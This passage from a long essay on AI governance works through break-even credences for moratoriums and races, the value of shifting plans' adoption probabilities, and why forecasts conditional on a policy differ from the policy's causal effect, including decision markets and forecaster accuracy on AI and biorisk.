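The rest of the argument depends on how large that ratio is:

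| Gain if hard, compared with loss if easy | Break-even credence |
|---|---|
| 20 times as large | 5% |
| 10 times | 9% |
| 4 times | 20% |
| 2 times | 33% |
| Equal | 50% |
| Half as large | 67% |

The commenter did not say what "modest" meant. If it means 20%, the gain has to be more than four times the loss, and if it means 5%, more than nineteen times. The argument also assumes that a moratorium would prevent most of the catastrophe if alignment is hard, and that somebody can bring one about.

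The exception for a permanent moratorium covers more cases than it seems to. It makes sense only if success is measured by the chance of a great future. If the goal is only to avoid misaligned takeover, a permanent moratorium succeeds completely, because nobody ever builds an AI that could take over. Suppose that the chance of a great future without a moratorium is 90% if alignment is easy and 30% if it is hard, and that a moratorium that is sure to end changes these to 88% and 70%. If the moratorium might never end, and no great future is possible unless it does, the 88% and 70% both fall in proportion to the chance that it never ends.

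| Chance that it never ends | Loss if easy | Gain if hard | Break-even credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 points | 40 points | 5% |
| 5% | 6.4 points | 36.5 points | 15% |
| 10% | 10.8 points | 33 points | 25% |
| 20% | 19.6 points | 26 points | 43% |
| 30% | 28.4 points | 19 points | 60% |

A 10% chance that the moratorium becomes permanent raises the break-even credence from 5% to 25%. If that chance is above about 57%, the moratorium does worse even if alignment is hard. These figures assume that a permanent moratorium is no better than extinction, which counts heavily against moratoriums. Someone who thought life without superintelligence was half as good as a great future would get a break-even credence of about 13% instead of 25% for the same 10% chance. The commenter's conclusion could still hold in that case, depending again on what counts as modest.

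A moratorium could also do harm whether alignment is hard or easy. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that a global pause is unlikely ever to happen, and that enforcing one would increase the risk of permanent global tyranny by an unacceptable amount. That added risk would reduce the gain if alignment is hard and increase the loss if it is easy. In the example with a gain of 40 and a loss of 4, ten points of extra tyranny risk would change them to 30 and 14 and raise the break-even from 9% to 32%, or about 2.3 percentage points for each point of risk.

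The ten points must be risk added to the baseline, and Scher and colleagues believe their halt would lower the risk of authoritarianism. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, has a similar worry about power but reaches a different overall view. His main concern about international restraint is that many versions would concentrate power and centralise AI development, and he also worries about giving ground to authoritarian regimes. He still thinks people should try hard to be able to slow AI down when safety requires it. He gives no figure for the tyranny risk, but his view is consistent with a smaller figure, or with a larger estimate of what the extra time would achieve.

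The commenter's argument can also fail because the gain is too small. Another commenter on the analysis expected a ban on large training runs to cause only a minor delay, because researchers would turn to making small-scale AI more efficient. If a moratorium gained 4 points in the hard world, the same as it lost in the easy one, it would break even at a 50% credence that alignment is hard. The gain would also be small if ten more years of research were not enough to solve alignment. In that case, becoming more pessimistic about alignment could weaken the argument for a temporary moratorium and strengthen the argument for a very long one. A single credence that alignment is "hard" can therefore be misleading, because it combines problems that extra years would solve with problems that they would not.

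A co-author of the analysis replied to the commenter that the chart shows the best strategy when the difficulty is known with certainty, and conceded that the moratorium would probably do better in a model with full probability distributions. The co-author still did not accept that pushing for a moratorium is the safer choice, because it is less likely to be adopted than the other strategies and a partly successful one could put reckless developers in the lead.

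### A credence about the other side

The commenter made the same claim about racing, that it would be right only for people who are extremely confident that alignment is easy and that they know how soon transformative AI will arrive. But a government deciding whether to race also needs to estimate how likely its rival is to race.

Carlsmith gives an example with two countries. The risk of extinction is 50% if the first country builds superintelligence and its rival does not, 60% if the rival builds it first, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival holds back, the first country lowers the risk by 40 points by holding back too. If the rival rushes, holding back raises the risk by 10 points, assuming that the first country would have won the race. This gain and loss can be weighed like those above, so the break-even credence that the rival will hold back is 10/50, or 20%.

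That figure counts only extinction. Suppose the government also thinks that a surviving world run by its rival is worth half as much as one it runs itself, and that a shared world is worth three quarters as much. Holding back then loses 30 points if the rival rushes and gains 17.5 if the rival holds back, so it is worthwhile only if the probability that the rival holds back is above 63%. How much a government dislikes its rival can therefore matter more than its estimates of the risk.

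Carlsmith argues that the AI race, often described as a prisoner's dilemma, may be closer to a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does, while in a stag hunt each side does best by doing what the other does. He adds that expectations can then be self-fulfilling, since a country that assumes its rival will race has a reason to race too. He also accepts that some leaders may not believe in the danger at all and would race regardless. Such leaders see almost no gain from mutual restraint, so no change in their credence about what the rival will do would make them slow down.

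Governments can give each other evidence about their intentions, but they cannot choose how hard alignment is. With the 20% break-even, a government that sees a 15% chance that the other country will show restraint should race. If inspections raised that estimate to 30%, it should hold back, although AI would be as dangerous as before. In this example, funding inspections would be more useful than lowering the 10% risk that remains when both countries go slowly. Even if that risk fell to zero, a government with a 15% estimate should still race, because it would expect to lose 8.5 points by holding back and gain only 7.5.

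### Moving a plan's chance of adoption

The calculations so far assume that somebody can choose a plan and carry it out, but most people who work on AI governance can only make a plan slightly more likely. The value of their work is the change in probability multiplied by the difference in effectiveness between the plan that becomes more likely and the plan that becomes less likely.

By Lifland's median estimates, moving one percentage point of adoption probability from Plan D (the race) to Plan A lowers takeover risk by 0.47 points, while moving it from D to C+ (domestic regulation) lowers the risk by 0.20 points. Work on Plan A therefore does more good if it moves more than about 0.43 times as many points (0.20/0.47) as the same amount of work on C+. For example, a campaign that could add either one point to A or two points to C+ would avoid more risk by choosing A (0.47 points versus 0.40).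 The threshold is almost the same, at 0.47, if plans are compared by the chance of a great future instead of takeover risk.

The threshold changes if not all of Plan A's extra probability comes from the race. A campaign for an international deal might win over people who would otherwise have passed domestic regulation, and moving from C+ to A lowers risk by only 27 points. If half of the extra probability came from C+ and half from D, each point of probability shifted to Plan A would avoid 0.37 points of risk, and the threshold would rise to about 0.54.

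The credence that alignment is hard has little effect on how the two plans compare. If neither plan changes anything when alignment is easy, doubling the credence doubles the value of both and leaves their ratio the same. The credence could matter a great deal to a donor choosing between AI governance and malaria, but hardly at all to one choosing between a treaty and a domestic law. It would matter more to the second donor if one of the plans would do a lot of harm if alignment is easy.

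Nobody has measured how many percentage points a given effort would shift a plan's probability of adoption. One simple guess is that the same effort multiplies each plan's odds of adoption by the same factor. The table below uses a factor of 1.2 and takes its starting probabilities from the adoption estimates that five of *AI 2040*'s six authors gave. It assumes all the extra probability comes from D.

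| Starting probabilities | Takeover risk avoided by work on A | Takeover risk avoided by work on C+ |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoints (A 9%, C+ 16.5%) | 0.76 points | 0.53 points |
| A at its lowest, C+ at its highest (3%, 25%) | 0.27 points | 0.71 points |
| A at its highest, C+ at its lowest (15%, 8%) | 1.16 points | 0.29 points |

The authors disagree enough about adoption to change which plan is better to work on, even though every row uses the same estimates of how well the plans work. With C+ at its midpoint, work on A does better if A's starting probability is above about 6%. The 5–20% range that Rodriguez and Cox report for Plan A "or something like it" is almost entirely above 6%, while the authors' range of 3–15% includes values on both sides.

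The guess about equal factors may overstate the case for Plan A, which needs at least two governments to agree. Suppose a campaign in Washington could add one percentage point to either the chance of the United States offering China a deal or the chance of domestic regulation. If the United States would return to Plan D after China refused, the campaign should aim for the deal only if the chance of China accepting is above 43%. If the United States would regulate its own companies after a refusal, aiming for the deal is at least as good as aiming for regulation, whatever the chance of China accepting.

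China's response to a proposed deal would depend partly on the terms. In the main story of *AI 2040*, China accepts. In the supplementary story about Plan C, according to Hamamoto, the talks fail because the United States won't allow Chinese inspectors into its data centres. A campaign that persuaded Washington to propose a deal but not to accept inspections might therefore achieve very little.

The AI Futures Project has put a good deal of effort into domestic regulation since it published Plan A. In August 2026, Hamamoto reports, it proposed four options for pacing American companies:

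- a temporary pause on improving frontier capabilities
- minimum shares of computing power for outside customers (say 70%) and for transparent safety work (say 25%)
- a limit on which models companies may use to automate AI research, such as only those that finished training at least nine months earlier
- a maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would enforce

In September, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that cutting the share of computing power that leading companies devote to AI research from about half to roughly 10% would slow the race considerably. Someone who thinks an international deal would work much better can still consistently spend an afternoon discussing with senators a measure they could pass without other countries' agreement.

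### Effects have a ceiling, but adoption can vary enormously

Lifland puts the chance of avoiding takeover under Plan D at 25%, so even a plan that was certain to prevent takeover would gain only 75 percentage points. C+ already gains 20. A better design than C+ can therefore multiply the value of a point of adoption by at most 3.75.

Differences in how much a campaign can shift the chance of adoption have no comparable limit. Suppose a million-dollar campaign could raise the chance of a domestic law by one percentage point, or that of a worldwide treaty by a hundredth of a point. If the law had the effect of C+ and the treaty were perfect, the campaign for the law would still avoid about 27 times as much risk. A campaign could easily shift the chance of an ordinary bill by a hundred or more times as much as that of a plan that depends on several hostile governments, or that no official has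 heard of yet.

Differences in effectiveness can still outweigh differences in adoption. The ceiling of 3.75 exists because C+ is already a fairly strong plan. A weak law, such as one requiring companies to publish documents they already publish, could have almost no effect. If it lowered takeover risk by 0.05 points, a campaign for it would have to raise adoption by 940 times as many points as a campaign for Plan A to do as much good. If a plan makes things worse, each extra point of adoption adds to the harm.

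Effectiveness also decides between two proposals that are equally easy to promote. If two drafts of a treaty need the same officials, negotiations and votes, and no government minds which it signs, the draft with the stronger inspection clause is better. In practice governments may care a great deal about the clause, and then the choice again depends partly on which draft is more likely to be adopted.

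A plan's current probability is weak evidence of how far effort could raise it. AI Futures Project calls Plan A "plausible enough to aim for", which is reasonable for a plan with a 3–15% chance if work on it can still add a percentage point or two. A plan with a 50% chance could be a poor use of effort if its success depends on an election that nobody in AI governance can influence.

### Where effort should go

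Greenblatt rated Plan A the safest but wanted most effort to go into Plans C and D, and he stressed the role of AI companies' staff and leaders. The Effective Altruism Forum essay about political will used the same risk estimates to argue for nearly the opposite, that many more people should spend their time persuading policymakers. Its author runs a think tank that does this work, and asks readers to take that into account.

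Both conclusions can follow from the same figures, because people can reduce the risk in a world heading for Plan D either by replacing the plan or by making it safer. Suppose that technical work could lower the risk under Plan D by 5 percentage points, an invented figure. Greenblatt gives Plan D a 28% chance, so the work would reduce total risk by 0.28 × 5, or 1.4 points. To match that, advocates would have to shift about 3.7 points of probability from Plan D to Plan A, using Greenblatt's 2025 estimate of a 38-point gap in risk between the plans, or 5.4 points using his 2026 estimate of about 26. Either shift would be a major achievement, since Plan A's total chance is between 3% and 15%.

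Greenblatt's recommendation therefore makes sense if advocates can move only a fraction of a point, and the essay's makes sense if they can move several. Both sides could accept the same risk estimates and still disagree, as they do, about how much extra effort would change what governments and companies are willing to do. The essay criticizes Greenblatt's framework for taking political will as given when people could be working to increase it.

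The number of people already doing each kind of work also matters. In Lifland's comparison, as Hamamoto reports it, Plan D gets 200 researcher-years of safety work and Plan A gets a million. Ten more researcher-years would add 5% to the total under Plan D and almost nothing under Plan A, which is a good reason to do technical work with Plan D in mind. Advocates can make a similar argument. The essay cites an estimate of about 56 full-time advocates and about 203 researchers in American AI governance, and its author would like there to be as many advocates as researchers, or even three times as many. A shortage of people often means that the next one can do a lot, but it can also mean that others tried the work and found that it achieved little.

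Carlsmith supports significant effort towards restraint but disagrees with advocates who want the AI safety community to mostly give up on technical work. He thinks that even people who expect alignment to be difficult have good reason to learn how to make AIs safe, and especially how to make AIs that can safely do alignment research. Technical work also makes advocacy more valuable, because a slowdown reduces risk mostly through the research that people do during it. The gap between Plans A and D would shrink if nobody had prepared research worth doing. Each kind of work also becomes less valuable at the margin as more people do it, so the best division of effort probably includes both.

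The disagreement is also smaller than it first appears. A company that decides to spend a month of its lead on safety moves from Plan D to Plan C, and somebody has to persuade its leaders to do that. On Greenblatt's 2026 figures, this would do nearly as much good as moving to Plan A, though the two estimates may not be comparable. He also recommends building political will in Plan E, where almost nobody works on the problem. The essay says people needn't jump from D to A, because each step in between lowers the risk. Much of the dispute may therefore be about whom to persuade. The essay's author puts the number of policymakers and other influential people who matter at 100 to 1,000. A company's leadership is a much smaller group, and safety staff already work in the same building.

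Some evidence suggests that political will can grow quickly. By the essay's count, 40 members of the US Congress have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, and the number has doubled about every five and a half months. Only about three have gone much further. The trend does not show how much of the growth advocates caused, because AI was also improving quickly. The author concedes that the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, and the company's meeting with the White House afterwards, may have raised politicians' awareness of cyber risks more than all the civil-society groups combined. If events like these cause most of the growth, an extra advocate contributes less than the trend suggests. The author answers that an alarming event leads to regulation only where people have prepared officials to understand it, which is plausible but hard to check after the fact.

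A case from Canada is better evidence of the effect of one extra person. According to the essay, a single employee of the campaign group ControlAI brought together a cross-party group of members of parliament and prompted a series of hearings on superintelligence. That is a lot for one person to achieve, and the same hearings seem unlikely to have happened anyway. But this is one success that an advocate chose to describe, and holding hearings is far short of passing a law. A fair test would compare this campaign with similar ones that failed.

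Advocacy groups could produce better evidence by choosing at random which legislators' offices to brief repeatedly this year, then comparing how many of the chosen legislators and how many of the others sponsor a bill or ask for a hearing. That would measure the effect on individual legislators, but not the chance that their bills pass. Even this would be difficult for the international plans, because nobody can randomly assign the leaders of the United States and China to receive briefings.

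Greenblatt's side of the comparison needs evidence too, because technical work lowers the risk under Plan D only if companies use it. The essay cites SaferAI, a group that rates companies' risk management and gives the best company 35%. A company that adopted every good practice already used somewhere in the industry would score 59%. If companies leave that many known measures unused, inventing more may help less than Greenblatt's recommendation requires, and persuading the companies' leaders may help more. A record of which safety proposals companies adopted, how long it took and who pushed for them would help settle how much of the effort inside companies should go into persuasion.

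## Why a forecast conditional on a policy is not the policy's effect

Nobody has yet tried most proposals for governing advanced AI, so researchers who want to know how much a policy would help often ask forecasters. They usually ask how likely a catastrophe is if governments adopt the policy, and how likely it is if they don't. Each answer is a conditional forecast, meaning a probability for an outcome given that some event occurs. The researchers then subtract one answer from the other and treat the difference as the policy's effect.

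*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger et al., 2024) reports a survey that applied this method to nuclear weapons, with 110 experts and 41 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). Participants estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045, and how that probability would change if governments implemented each of six policies. The two policies they favoured most were a secure communications network for the leaders of nuclear-armed states and "failsafe reviews", in which each state looks for ways its weapons could be used by accident. Participants also estimated each policy's chance of adoption, with and without $500 million spent promoting it. The table gives the median answers.

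| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of nuclear catastrophe by 2045 | 5% | 1% |
| Relative cut in risk from the network | 25% | 15% |
| Relative cut in risk from failsafe reviews | 20% | 10% |
| Network's chance of adoption, without and with funding | 15%, 25% | 10%, 18% |
| Failsafe reviews' chance of adoption, without and with funding | 15%, 30% | 7%, 10% |

A funder could use these answers to choose between the two policies. On the experts' figures, spending $500 million on the network avoids 0.125 percentage points of risk (a quarter of 5%, times ten points of adoption), and spending it on failsafe reviews avoids 0.15 points, although the experts think the network would work better if adopted. On the superforecasters' figures, the network avoids about four times as much risk as the reviews. Multiplying medians gives only a rough estimate. More seriously, the cuts in risk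 are effects of the policy only if the forecasters imagined otherwise the same world with and without it.

### How a helpful policy can look harmful

Governments often adopt safety policies after a frightening event, which may itself be a sign that the world is dangerous. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, a warning incident might prompt governments to act.

| | Incident | No incident |
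|---|---|---|
| Chance of this state | 30% | 70% |
| Chance that governments adopt the policy | 80% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe without the policy | 40% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe with the policy | 30% | 5% |

The policy lowers the risk in both columns, but a forecaster who reasons correctly from the table's numbers will still give a higher risk if the policy is adopted than if it isn't.

The chance of adoption is 31%, of which 24 points come from worlds with an incident (0.3 × 0.8) and 7 from worlds without one (0.7 × 0.1). If governments adopt the policy, the chance that an incident came first is 24/31, or 77%, and the risk of catastrophe is 0.77 × 30% + 0.23 × 5%, or about 24%. If governments don't adopt it, the chance of an incident is 6/69, or 9%, and the risk is 0.09 × 40% + 0.91 × 10%, or about 13%. Anyone who treats the difference between these risks as the policy's effect will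 conclude that the policy adds more than 11 points of risk.

The policy's causal effect is the change in risk from introducing it while the circumstances that prompt policies stay the same. The chance of an incident is therefore 30% with or without the policy. The risk is 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10% = 19% without the policy and 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 5% = 12.5% with it, so the policy lowers the risk by 6.5 percentage points.

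The two quantities have similar formulas, where s is a state of the world:

P(catastrophe | policy) = Σ P(s | policy) × P(catastrophe | policy, s)

P(catastrophe | do(policy)) = Σ P(s) × P(catastrophe | policy, s)

Statisticians write "do" for something that a person brings about rather than observes. The two sums contain the same risks and differ only in their weights, because learning that governments adopted the policy raises the probability of an incident, while imposing the policy does not.

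The mistake can be large even when the link between incidents and policies is weak. The next table varies only how often governments adopt the policy after an incident. The true effect is a fall of 6.5 points in every row.

| Chance of adoption after an incident | Forecast with the policy | Forecast without it | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5% | 19% | −6.5 points |
| 25% | 18% | 18% | none |
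| 50% | 22% | 16% | +6 points |
| 80% | 24% | 13% | +12 points |

The conditional forecasts are correct only in the top row, where an incident does not influence adoption. If governments are two and a half times as likely to adopt a useful policy after an incident, the policy already appears to do nothing.

The bias can also make a policy look better than it is. Suppose a treaty has no effect on the risk of catastrophe, but governments are more likely to sign it when relations between them are good. There is a 30% chance that relations are good. Governments sign the treaty with 80% probability if relations are good and 10% if they are bad. The risk of catastrophe is 10% when relations are good and 30% when they are bad. The conditional forecasts are then about 14.5% with the treaty and 28% without it, so the treaty appears to roughly halve the risk even though it has no effect. *AI 2040*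 gives estimates for its plans that could contain some of this bias, since governments that attempt Plan A are probably more careful than governments that don't.

There is some evidence that forecasters expect incidents to lead to policies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of its standing panel, which includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Some participants expected warning events to trigger protective mandates before AI could cause a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 50% chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2035. Together these imply about a 31% chance by 2035, close to the invented 30%.

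Conditional forecasts are the right tool for judging how worried to be after an event. The median expert in the nuclear study thought the risk of nuclear catastrophe would roughly double if China invaded Taiwan. A person who hears of an invasion should use that figure directly, whatever caused the invasion. METR (2025), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, used conditional forecasts similarly in a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how fast AI would progress and how it would affect society, given several hypothetical results on capability tests. A test result is evidence about the world, so the forecasts should reflect everything it reveals.

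When people forecast risk under a policy, it is often unclear which question they have answered. One participant, asked how the risk would change "if the policy were implemented", may imagine today's world with a new law added, which is close to the causal question. Another may consider what must have happened for the law to pass. In the worked example, one of them would answer 12.5% and the other 24%, though they hold the same beliefs. The median of a mixed group could be anywhere between the two.

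### Asking about the effect directly

One remedy is to ask about the policy separately in each circumstance in which it might be adopted. In the example, a researcher would ask for the risk with and without the policy after an incident, the same two risks without an incident, and the chance of an incident. Weighting the two differences by the chance of each circumstance gives the correct average effect, 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.5 points. The separate answers are also useful because they show that a campaign for the policy reduces risk by 10 points if it succeeds after an incident and by 5 points if it succeeds without one.

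Every extra yes-or-no circumstance doubles the number of questions. Four circumstances would take 32 risk forecasts for a single policy, some of them about very unlikely combinations of circumstances. This method also doesn't remove the influence of any cause left off the list. Researchers also have to exclude anything that the policy itself changes. If a treaty works by slowing AI progress, and forecasters consider fast and slow progress separately, their answers will miss most of the treaty's benefit.

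A researcher can instead ask forecasters to suppose that the policy is adopted by chance or imposed by fiat. For example, the researcher might ask them to suppose that a lottery on 1 January 2028 decides whether the treaty comes into force, and to estimate the risk in each case. This takes only two forecasts and deals with every common cause, including those nobody has thought of. But the lottery will never take place, so nobody can score the forecasts or reward accurate forecasters.

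The fiat question is also ambiguous about political will. A treaty imposed on two governments that dislike it would probably fail because they would cheat, whereas governments that chose the same treaty might enforce it well. Political will is therefore partly a common cause, which the question should hold fixed, and partly something the treaty needs in order to work. Unless the researcher specifies how willing the governments are, some forecasters will estimate the effect of a treaty between governments that support it, and others the effect of a treaty between governments that would undermine it.

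The third remedy is to make some real decisions at random. A regulator with enough staff to audit ten of thirty AI companies this year could choose the ten by lot. Whether a company was audited would then not depend on anything about the company, so a forecast conditional on an audit would also be a forecast of the audit's effect, and the results would show who had forecast well. Such experiments suit audits, inspections and reporting rules. They don't suit a treaty on superintelligence, because no president would decide by lot whether to sign it, and one treaty would be too small an experiment anyway.

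### Decision markets

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a form of government, called futarchy, that depends on conditional forecasts. Voters would choose a measure of national welfare, and the government would use betting markets to choose policies. Traders would bet on welfare in two markets for each proposal. One market would refund all bets if the government rejected the proposal, and the other would refund them if the government adopted it. The government would adopt the proposal if the prices implied higher expected welfare with it than without it.

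Betting money on conditional forecasts makes the problem worse, because traders profit only by predicting what will actually happen. Suppose politicians in the warning-incident example decide in the usual way, and traders can buy a contract that pays $1 if a catastrophe occurs. The contract should trade at about 24 cents in the "adopted" market and 13 cents in the "rejected" one. A trader who knew the causal figure was 12.5% and sold the "adopted" contract for 12.5 cents would lose about 12 cents per contract on average if the policy was adopted.

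Bloggers have pointed this out repeatedly. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, from 2015, gives a worked example of an American presidential election in which a society run by futarchy makes the wrong choice. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* traces the argument through later posts and says that decision markets follow a form of evidential decision theory, which recommends what is correlated with good results rather than what causes them.

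In 2025, the blogger Dynomight revived the argument in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, which compares the markets to studies of vitamin D. People with high levels of the vitamin have lower death rates, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest the vitamin itself helps only a little. A market on whether a random person will die should show a lower price if the person has high vitamin D, even if every trader believes the vitamin does nothing. Hanson replied in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that the problem has known solutions, including using prices conditional on decisions made at random.

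The seriousness of the flaw depends on who makes the decision and what they know. Suppose the government has to follow the market, and any incident becomes public before trading closes. After an incident, traders compare a 30% risk with the policy to a 40% risk without it. If there is no incident, they compare 5% to 10%. Prices correctly favor the policy in both cases, so Hanson's description of the flaw as "minor" seems fair here. The flaw returns if officials can overrule the market or know things that traders don't, because their decision is then evidence about the danger.

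Dynomight disputes that putting markets in charge is enough, and early trading shows why it may not be. Suppose the policy is costly, so the government will adopt it only if the final prices show that it reduces risk by more than 7 percentage points. The government will then adopt it after an incident, when the reduction is 10 points, and reject it otherwise, when the reduction is 5 points. Before anyone knows whether there will be an incident, traders should price the risk at 30% in the "adopted" market and 10% in the "rejected" one, so the policy will appear to add 20 points of risk. The prices become useful only once traders know whether an incident has happened. Decisions about AI treaties would probably take years and draw on secret intelligence, so they are close to the worst case for a decision market.

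Othman and Sandholm identified a separate problem with incentives. Suppose a funder asks an adviser how likely each of two safety programmes is to succeed, and backs the one with the better chance. The funder pays the adviser 1 minus the squared error of the forecast for the programme that goes ahead. The adviser believes that one programme has a 50% chance and the other 10%. An honest report leads the funder to choose the better programme and earns the adviser 0.75 on average. If the adviser instead reports that the better programme has no chance, the funder backs the worse one, whose failure is easy to predict, and the adviser earns 0.91 on average. Othman and Sandholm found payment rules that keep a single adviser honest, but showed that no such rule works for a market of several forecasters when the decision-maker always picks the option that looks best.

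If the price in the "adopted" market is too optimistic, a trader who corrects it may cause the government to reject the policy. The bet is then void, so the trader earns nothing for being right.

Chen and co-authors solved this by giving every option some chance of being picked and dividing the payment for each forecast by that chance. If the decision-maker picks the worse-looking option 1% of the time, forecasts about it earn 100 times the usual payment when it is picked. The average payment for an accurate forecast therefore doesn't depend on how likely the option is to be picked, so forecasters have no reason to steer the decision. This result covered markets that pay each forecaster by a formula. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, showed how to get the same expected payments by letting people trade contracts, as in ordinary betting markets, although the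 spread of actual winnings may differ.

Random selection therefore solves both the incentive problem and the problem of confusing conditional forecasts with causal ones, but someone has to carry out the random choices. If a policy lowers catastrophe risk by 6.5 percentage points and the government rejects it at random 1% of the time, the random rejections add an average of 0.065 percentage points of risk. That may be worth accepting to learn whether the policy works. But random rejection could be politically impossible, because after a disaster officials would have to explain that they had rejected the safeguard by lot.

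Rare random choices also make payments difficult, because a one-in-a-thousand chance requires winnings a thousand times as large. An organiser could avoid this by running a thousand markets on different decisions and paying out on one chosen at random. A large city might have a thousand small decisions to make this way, but whether the United States and China sign a treaty on superintelligence is a single decision. In a market on misaligned takeover, the takeover itself might also prevent the winners from being paid.

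### What forecasters have estimated about AI policies

The closest attempt to forecast what an AI policy would do concerns biological weapons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Over three quarters of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

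The wording of the questions about safeguards matters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a memo on the same study, participants first assumed that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make living influenza virus. They then said how their forecasts would change with two measures in place. One required developers to keep the most advanced models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). The other, in major economies, required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

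| Condition | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI enables 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards lower the risk by 0.85 percentage points, or about two thirds. Holding AI capability fixed removes the most obvious common cause of safeguards and epidemics, because governments are more likely to require safeguards once AI has become dangerous. Comparing the 0.4% with the unconditional 0.3% would repeat the mistake in the warning-incident example by wrongly suggesting that the safeguards make an epidemic slightly more likely.

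The design does not remove every common cause. A government might impose screening because terrorists had just attempted an attack, or because it was unusually good at preventing attacks. These two reasons would bias the forecast in opposite directions, by unknown amounts. I suspect most participants imagined the rules added to an otherwise unchanged world, but the question did not require this. The 0.4% also assumes both measures together, so a legislator who can pass only the screening law should expect a smaller effect.

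In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. The 8-point gap is a poor estimate of how much a treaty slowing AI would reduce that risk. Without a treaty, progress might be slow because the technology is difficult or investors have lost interest. A treaty would slow AI in a world where it could have gone fast, and where it might speed up again if the treaty collapsed. The institute's staff claim only that the scenarios partially identify the extra risk from rapid progress.

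The median expert in the same survey gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because the models were already public. A forecast of whether governments will act can depend heavily on such details, and it does not measure how much the restriction would improve safety.

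*CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, by Brandt and Segal, describes a survey of foreign-policy experts about the world in 2035, run by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. In CFR's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, 43% of respondents indicated that a binding international treaty would concentrate AI capabilities, and more than 60% thought the same of a serious accident. Asking what an event would lead to is closer to asking about its effect than asking what would accompany it. But these answers give the direction of an effect but not its size, and they concern who will have advanced AI, not how likely a catastrophe is.

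### How accurate the forecasters have been

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's progress on tests. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the results for the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. On four questions about AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

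More recent forecasts have had the same problem. In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that the best AI system would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. One commenter points out that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems, so the jump was less dramatic than the percentages suggest. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that panel members raised their expectations of AI's impact over the nine months to spring 2026.

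Forecasters sometimes overestimate technology. Participants in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. A randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site showed that they have also overestimated how useful AI would be in a laboratory.

The trial is the best available check on whether forecasters can predict a causal effect. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters beforehand what share of each group would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

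| | Internet only | Internet and language models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | +15 points |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The forecasters expected the models to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no statistically significant difference. If the two groups were about equal in size, about five people succeeded without the models and four with them. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect then runs from −9 to +6 percentage points. The typical forecast of a 15-point increase was almost certainly too high, while the superforecasters' forecast of 8 points was only slightly above the interval.

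Parry and colleagues found that superforecasters predicted the success rates best and virologists worst. The two groups were much closer on the effect itself, which superforecasters overestimated by about 9 percentage points and virologists by about 11. In relative terms the virologists did better, because they expected the models to raise the success rate by a third, while superforecasters expected the rate to double. These differences are between medians of small groups, so they are not a reliable ranking. But they show that someone can be badly wrong about how often novices succeed and no worse than others about how much a tool helps them.

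The result changed the forecasters' estimates of danger modestly. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A modest change is reasonable because the trial tested models from mid-2025, and newer models may help more. But it also shows that forecasting a measurable effect is very different from forecasting a catastrophe.

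Conditional forecasts may also fail to describe what people would believe if the condition came true. In the 2025 biological-risk study, the median expert said that the risk would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. Yet forecasters in the later study began with a median of 0.3%, even though its definition of an outbreak was slightly broader. They were a different group, however, and may not have known about the test result.

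### Why success on benchmarks would not be enough

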